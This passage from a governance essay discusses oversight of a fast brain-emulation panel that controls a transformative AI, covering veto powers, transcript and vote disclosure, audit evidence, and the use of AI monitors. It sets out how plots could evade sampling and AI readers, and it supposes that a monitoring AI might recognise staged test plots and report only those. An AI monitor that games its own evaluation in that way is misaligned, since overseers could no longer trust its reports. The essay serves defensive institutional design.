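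By the time Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, the trust could appoint four of the seven directors. It can also remove the directors it elects, but NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trust has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive. To stop a dangerous release, the trustees would have to persuade their directors or replace them, and the release might happen before they could do either.

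NPR reports that all seven co-founders, together with a majority of voting shareholders, can dissolve the trust. The co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If those votes count towards the required majority, the seven could abolish the trust on their own. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a fight over safety. Each founder's stake is worth more than $20 billion, so a costly delay would give the founders a financial reason to do so.

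Requiring all seven founders to agree protects the trust because one dissenter can save it, much as a single informer can ruin the twelve-member plot. This protection is strongest when the founders think independently, but two of them are brother and sister, and all seven have worked together for years.

Anthropic's delay of Mythos is little guide to the trust's strength. Gadinis told NPR that the trust and the founders had been aligned, so nobody had to overrule anybody. Because the trust controls a majority of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under stock exchange rules and need not have an independent nominating committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, the chief executive's sister, on that committee. Designers who give a panel one strong veto should make sure that nobody treats it as a reason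 to drop other safeguards.

### When a veto has become a formality

A veto can remain in the charter long after it has stopped working, and one sign of this is that nobody ever objects. If five attentive veto-holders each make mistaken objections at the 5% rate used earlier, the chance that they raise none against twenty good decisions is about 0.6%. Twenty unanimous approvals therefore suggest that the veto-holders have stopped reading the proposals or that somebody settles the matter with them beforehand. Outsiders should also count private questions, which can delay a plan without a formal refusal, as Kolter's testimony shows.

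It is also a bad sign if the panel may overrule the refusal. In 2012, twelve national parliaments objected to a proposed European Union law on collective action, enough to force the European Commission to review it. Rost points out that the Commission could still have kept the proposal, and that it cited a lack of support among governments when it withdrew it. The parliaments' objection alone might not have been enough.

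Outsiders should be suspicious if veto-holders learn of decisions only after the panel has carried them out, have no staff of their own, or get all their information from the panel's AI. Access can also turn out to be narrower than promised. Altman said he would grant outside safety researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot programme much more restrictive.

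The surest way for outsiders to test their veto is to use it when little depends on it. They could switch off the panel's members for an unannounced hour every three months, check that the AI refuses new orders, and see whether hospitals and power grids keep running. If the operator keeps finding reasons to postpone the drill, outsiders should assume that they no longer control the switch.

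## Making the panel's conduct visible to outsiders

Veto-holders and courts can act only against plans and abuses they know about. Researchers have measured what happened when local governments had to open their accounts and when central bankers learned the public would read their discussions. Nobody has tried anything similar with emulations, so claims about brain records, AI readers and panel members who run very fast rest on argument, not evidence.

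### Five things a panel could show

A panel could publish its decisions, its reasons, recordings of its discussions, its use of resources, or even the activity of its members' brains.

| What outsiders see | Who could read it | What it would prove |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Anyone | What the panel officially ordered |
| Reasons | Anyone with patience, and specialists for technical plans | That a defensible argument exists, whether or not it moved the members |
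| Recorded deliberation | Trained readers with a lot of time, or an AI | Who argued for what while the recording ran |
| Use of resources | Auditors and hardware engineers | Where the chips, electricity and money went |
| Internal states | Nobody yet, except in fragments | What the neurons did, which may not reveal what the member intended |

A list of the panel's decisions proves little if the AI also accepts unpublished orders, so outsiders should get the list from the AI's own log. The panel can easily write reasons for a decision after making it, and if it wanted to favour one company, it could nearly always find a respectable argument for doing so.

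Resource use is harder to fake. At a speed-up of 5, a secret thirteenth emulation would need about 20,000 chips drawing up to 14 megawatts. An inspector could notice that load with a meter on the power line, without reading anything the members wrote. But the panel might hide it within the much larger power consumption of its AI, so auditors would need to know what each group of chips is running.

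Investigators would struggle to read a member's intentions from even a complete record of her brain activity, though brain records look like the most revealing of the five. An emulation that advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds passes through 36 million states in one subjective hour, each covering some 86 billion neurons. To find a planned theft in that record, an investigator would have to distinguish it from a fear that a colleague is planning one. Testers could look for signs of deceit by recording copies instructed to lie. But a member who had persuaded herself that the theft was for everyone's good might show none of those signs, because she would not be lying.

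### The transcripts nobody knew about

The best evidence on recorded deliberation comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates. Its staff taped the meetings to help write the minutes, and members believed the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993 most of them discovered that typed transcripts had survived in an archive. Under political pressure, the Federal Reserve agreed to publish the old transcripts, and later agreed to publish all future ones as well, with a five-year delay.

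Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, compared how the 19 members serving at the time of the discovery spoke before and after it, from 1989 to 1997. They counted words, questions and numbers, and used software to sort the speech into topics. In the policy debate, the average member afterwards spoke 30% more words and used 45% more numbers, but made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions. Alan Greenspan, the chairman, had warned Congress that publication would produce "a sterile set of bland pronouncements", and the meetings did become more scripted.

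The economy recovered in the same years, and the staff began to edit the transcripts lightly, which may have removed some short remarks. Hansen and colleagues therefore also compared newcomers with members who had spent longer at the central bank, reasoning that newcomers have more of a reputation to build. Publication seems to have made newcomers both more timid and more diligent. In the policy debate, they cut back their questions much more than colleagues with twenty more years of experience did, and they became slightly less likely to disagree with Greenspan. But in the earlier part of the meeting, for which members prepare in advance, they used more figures and raised a wider range of topics.

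To find out which effect mattered more, Hansen and colleagues checked whether the topics a member raised turned up later in what the others said. Newcomers became more influential by this measure, including with Greenspan, so the researchers concluded that the gain in diligence was at least as large as the loss in candour. That inference is reasonable, but it is a weak basis for a constitution because the study did not measure whether interest-rate decisions improved.

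Members could also talk without being recorded. Greenspan used to visit the other Washington governors one by one in the week before a meeting. Hansen and colleagues found stronger results when they left those governors out, so the private visits do not explain the results. Emulations would have fewer places to talk unrecorded, though they could still use hints and private codes.

The five-year delay would work poorly for a fast panel. Members running at 100 times human speed would wait 500 subjective years for publication, and few of them would worry about their reputations that far ahead. To give them a five-year wait in subjective time, outsiders would have to publish after about 18 calendar days.

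### Why showing votes can make members conform

Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, explains how watching an expert's actions can hurt outsiders, even though watching the results helps them. In his model, the expert wants to look able but does not know how able she is. She gets a private impression of which choice is right before choosing.

His numerical example fits a panel member who has to judge whether an outbreak will become an epidemic. Suppose the two outcomes are equally likely, and half of all members are able. An able member always recognises a coming epidemic, but when none is coming, she is right only half the time. A less able member always guesses.

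A member whose impression is that an epidemic is coming is therefore more likely to be able (60%) than a member with the opposite impression (33%). Suppose outsiders see each vote, later learn what happened, and expect members to vote as they really think.

| Her vote | If an epidemic comes | If none comes |
|---|---|---|
| "Epidemic" | 67% likely to be able | 50% likely to be able |
| "No epidemic" | Certainly not able | 50% likely to be able |

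Voting "no epidemic" can only hurt her reputation, so she votes "epidemic" whatever she thinks. Every other member does the same, and they are right half the time. If outsiders learn only whether she was right, they put the chance that she is able at 60% if she was right and 33% if she was wrong. She then does best by voting according to her own impression, and she is right 62.5% of the time.

Public votes encourage conformity only when one opinion is much better evidence of ability than the other. If able members also recognised at least three quarters of the harmless outbreaks, they would vote honestly in public, and outsiders would learn more about whom to reappoint. The fear of being proved wrong also discourages conformity, so publishing votes is safer when outsiders can reliably observe how decisions turn out. Prat concludes that nobody should reveal an action before its consequences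 are visible. He notes that more than thirty countries have open-government codes, and all of them allow some secrecy while a decision is being made.

Prat's expert has no wish to steal, but a panel member might. Outsiders need to see the accounts promptly to catch a theft, and veto-holders need to see a plan before the panel carries it out. The charter could require the panel to disclose both immediately, but keep each member's arguments and vote from the public until the results are known. Some results take decades, so the charter should also set a latest date for publishing the arguments and votes. In the meantime, confidential readers could search the sealed discussions for plots, provided they don't grade anyone's judgement.

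Outsiders will be tempted to unseal the panel's votes early. In Prat's model, they would learn the most from seeing a completed vote in exactly the cases where members would have conformed if they had expected to be observed. Outsiders must therefore be unable to bring the unsealing date forward at will.

### Ten million hours a year

Twelve panel members running at 100 times normal speed produce about 10.5 million hours of experience each calendar year. If a full-time reader works 1,800 hours a year and needs an hour to follow each recorded hour, reading 1% of the record takes about 58 readers, and reading all of it takes about 5,800.

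Suppose the 58 choose their hours at random. If they understand every hour they read, the chance that they catch a plot spread over n recorded hours is

1 − (0.99)^n.

That is 18% for a plot that takes up 20 recorded hours and 63% for one that takes up 100. Each member is recorded separately, so a three-hour meeting of seven members produces 21 recorded hours. Seven members could fill 100 recorded hours in a single long discussion that takes less than nine minutes of calendar time.

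Readers would not understand every hour they saw. People who have worked together for a subjective century probably finish each other's sentences, and a plot might sound like a dull exchange about maintenance. If readers recognised only a quarter of the incriminating hours they saw, the chances would fall to 5% and 22%.

These odds deter a plot only if the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the gain. An immediate penalty would have to be more than 5.5 times the gain if the chance of detection is 18%, but only about 1.6 times if it is 63%. If the penalty is ten times the gain, a 1% sample deters any plot that leaves more than about ten recorded hours, but not one that seven members can agree on in less than an hour and a half. With the 3% discount per subjective year assumed earlier, that penalty must also come within about ten calendar weeks to deter a 20-hour plot.

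More readers would help: about 800 would catch the 20-hour plot 95% of the time, and even 5,800 would be a small staff for monitoring a body that serves 8 billion people. But each reader would see only a fragment, and a plot can look innocent in every fragment. Slowing the panel down would help more. At a speed-up of 5, about 290 people could read the entire record, and anyone who found something would have time to discuss it with others before the members moved on.

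### Who reads for the readers?

An AI could read all 10.5 million hours, keep up with the panel, and connect a remark with another made a subjective decade earlier. Suppose it flags 90% of the hours that belong to a plot and 1% of the innocent ones. It would raise about 105,000 false alarms a year, which the same 58 people could check at an hour each. They would see about 18 of the plot's 20 hours, whereas with random sampling they would usually have seen none.

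The 90% figure is invented, and it rests on an unstated assumption that the AI's mistakes are unrelated to one another. Plotters who discovered what the AI overlooks could use all 20 hours in ways it would miss.

AI readers solve the problem of volume, but it matters who controls them. A reader that the panel controls is useless. One built by the developer of the panel's AI may share that AI's faults, or fail to report a plot that favours the developer. Even if a reader is honest and capable, whoever controls it would know every member's weaknesses and could use them for blackmail. They could also suppress an alarm, or invent one to get rid of a troublesome member.

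Outsiders could reduce these risks by using several AI readers from rival developers, each run by a separate body. An alarm from any one AI should go straight to people. The bodies could also insert staged plots into the record and count how many each AI reports, while human readers keep sampling hours that no AI has flagged. But an AI cleverer than its testers might recognise the staged plots and report only those.

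An aligned AI supervisor of the kind Dearnaley wants in *3. Uploading* would probably work, but anyone who had one would have little need for a panel. An AI that only flags passages for people to read, and can't give orders or punish anyone, requires much less trust.

### The case for mental privacy

There would be good reasons not to let investigators read a member's thoughts, even if they could do so perfectly. People try out ideas in private that they would never act on. A member might imagine accepting a bribe, feel disgusted and refuse it, and for a few seconds her thoughts would look much like those of a colleague who accepted. If reviewers punished such thoughts, members might learn to avoid whole subjects, including doubts about the panel's own policies. The central bankers asked fewer questions once they knew the public would eventually read their words, and members whose thoughts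 were on file would have more to fear than they did.

The template's memories also contain the secrets of other people, such as her spouse and friends, who never agreed to let investigators read them. Anyone who understands a mind that thoroughly can also manipulate it, and *3. Uploading* warns that thought police and mind control would both work better in a virtual world than in the physical one.

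Dearnaley nevertheless lists loss of mental privacy among the conditions society could attach to an upload's advantages, such as running fast and making copies. The argument is stronger for panel members than for uploads in general, because nobody has a right to a seat and someone who directs a transformative AI can do far more harm than a private citizen. Most people already expect ministers to disclose finances that others may keep private. But no human office has ever required access to its holder's thoughts, so the comparison supports some loss of privacy but doesn't show how much is justified.

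One reader of Dearnaley's essay went much further and said that, if humanity were desperate, he would use full access to an uploaded person's emulated brain to monitor, edit and control them, although he called the idea "pretty dystopian". This would be cruel, and it would also defeat the purpose of the panel, because outsiders would have chosen a member for her values and whoever edited her would be replacing those values with their own.

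Consent before scanning answers part of the objection. Templates could agree to monitoring when they volunteer, after being told clearly what investigators may read and when. But the emulation has to live with the agreement. She may have had a subjective century to change her mind, and if the scan killed her template, she can't return to the life she had before. Consent means more if she can withdraw it at any time by leaving office, and if she has a decent retirement to go to. A template also can't know what future technology will extract from a stored record, so investigators should erase brain records after a fixed period unless a case is open.

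A reasonable compromise is to record everything members communicate, every order they give and every resource they use, while keeping their brain records sealed. A court outside the panel could open the brain records from a particular period if other evidence already pointed to a serious abuse. Sealing these records would hide relatively little from outsiders, because members normally have to communicate to plot. But outsiders would miss tacit collusion, in which members who know each other well serve their own interests without discussing it. Brain records might reveal the motive in such a case, but they couldn't prove an agreement because there would be none.

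### What audits did in Brazil

Openness achieves little unless somebody can act on what it reveals. The clearest evidence comes from Brazil, where the federal government has used a public lottery since 2003 to choose which municipalities to audit. Ten to fifteen auditors spend a week or two in each place, checking accounts, inspecting building sites and confirming that services exist. The audit office publishes their report and sends it to prosecutors, the police and the local legislature.

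Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and raised the chance of subsequent legal action by 20%. They compared Brazilian municipalities selected for audit in the same lottery, some for the first time and others for the second or third, using audits from July 2006 to March 2013. Because the draws were random, the earlier audit is the likely cause of the difference. They measured corruption by counting irregularities such as rigged contracts and missing money. They found no effect on mismanagement, such as badly completed paperwork.

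The improvement was real but small. Auditors found that about 30% of the money they examined had been misused, or about 4.5 million reais a year in an average municipality. An 8% reduction saves about 355,000 reais of that. This probably understates the programme's effect, because mayors in the comparison group could also be selected by the audit lottery and heard about audits elsewhere. Each audit of a neighbouring municipality reduced corruption by 7.5% in municipalities with local AM radio, but had no detectable effect in those without local media.

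Courts seem to have mattered most. The rise in legal action came largely from municipalities with a judicial district, where it reached 35%. When Avis and colleagues fitted a model of mayors' and voters' choices to the data, fear of legal consequences accounted for 72% of the fall in corruption. That share depends on the model's assumptions, but it is consistent with where legal action rose. Avis and colleagues also repeat a blogger's story that after the radio announced one mayor's arrest, witnesses saw the mayor of a neighbouring town leaving in a small aeroplane.

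Surprise may matter too. Avis and colleagues contrast Brazil, where mayors could not predict when auditors would come, with Puerto Rico, where audit reports released just before an election reduced corruption only temporarily. The panel's auditors should also choose their dates by lot, since one calendar day's notice would give members running at 100 times human speed more than three subjective months to hide evidence of misconduct.

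Auditors could inspect a panel's accounts and hardware much as they inspect a town hall's, but the analogy is weak for punishment. A Brazilian mayor can go to prison or lose the right to stand for office because police and courts do not take orders from him. If panel members could ignore a court, or if the AI kept obeying a member after her conviction, publishing the evidence would inform outsiders of the theft without stopping it.

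Even people who see a warning sign and could act on it may hesitate, as OpenAI's staff did before the Hugging Face attack. The panel's charter should therefore specify in advance what happens after each kind of finding. For example, if auditors discover an unexplained emulation on the hardware, the operator should pause the members until somebody has explained it. A gap in the record should also lead to a pause, because otherwise plotters will learn to leave gaps.
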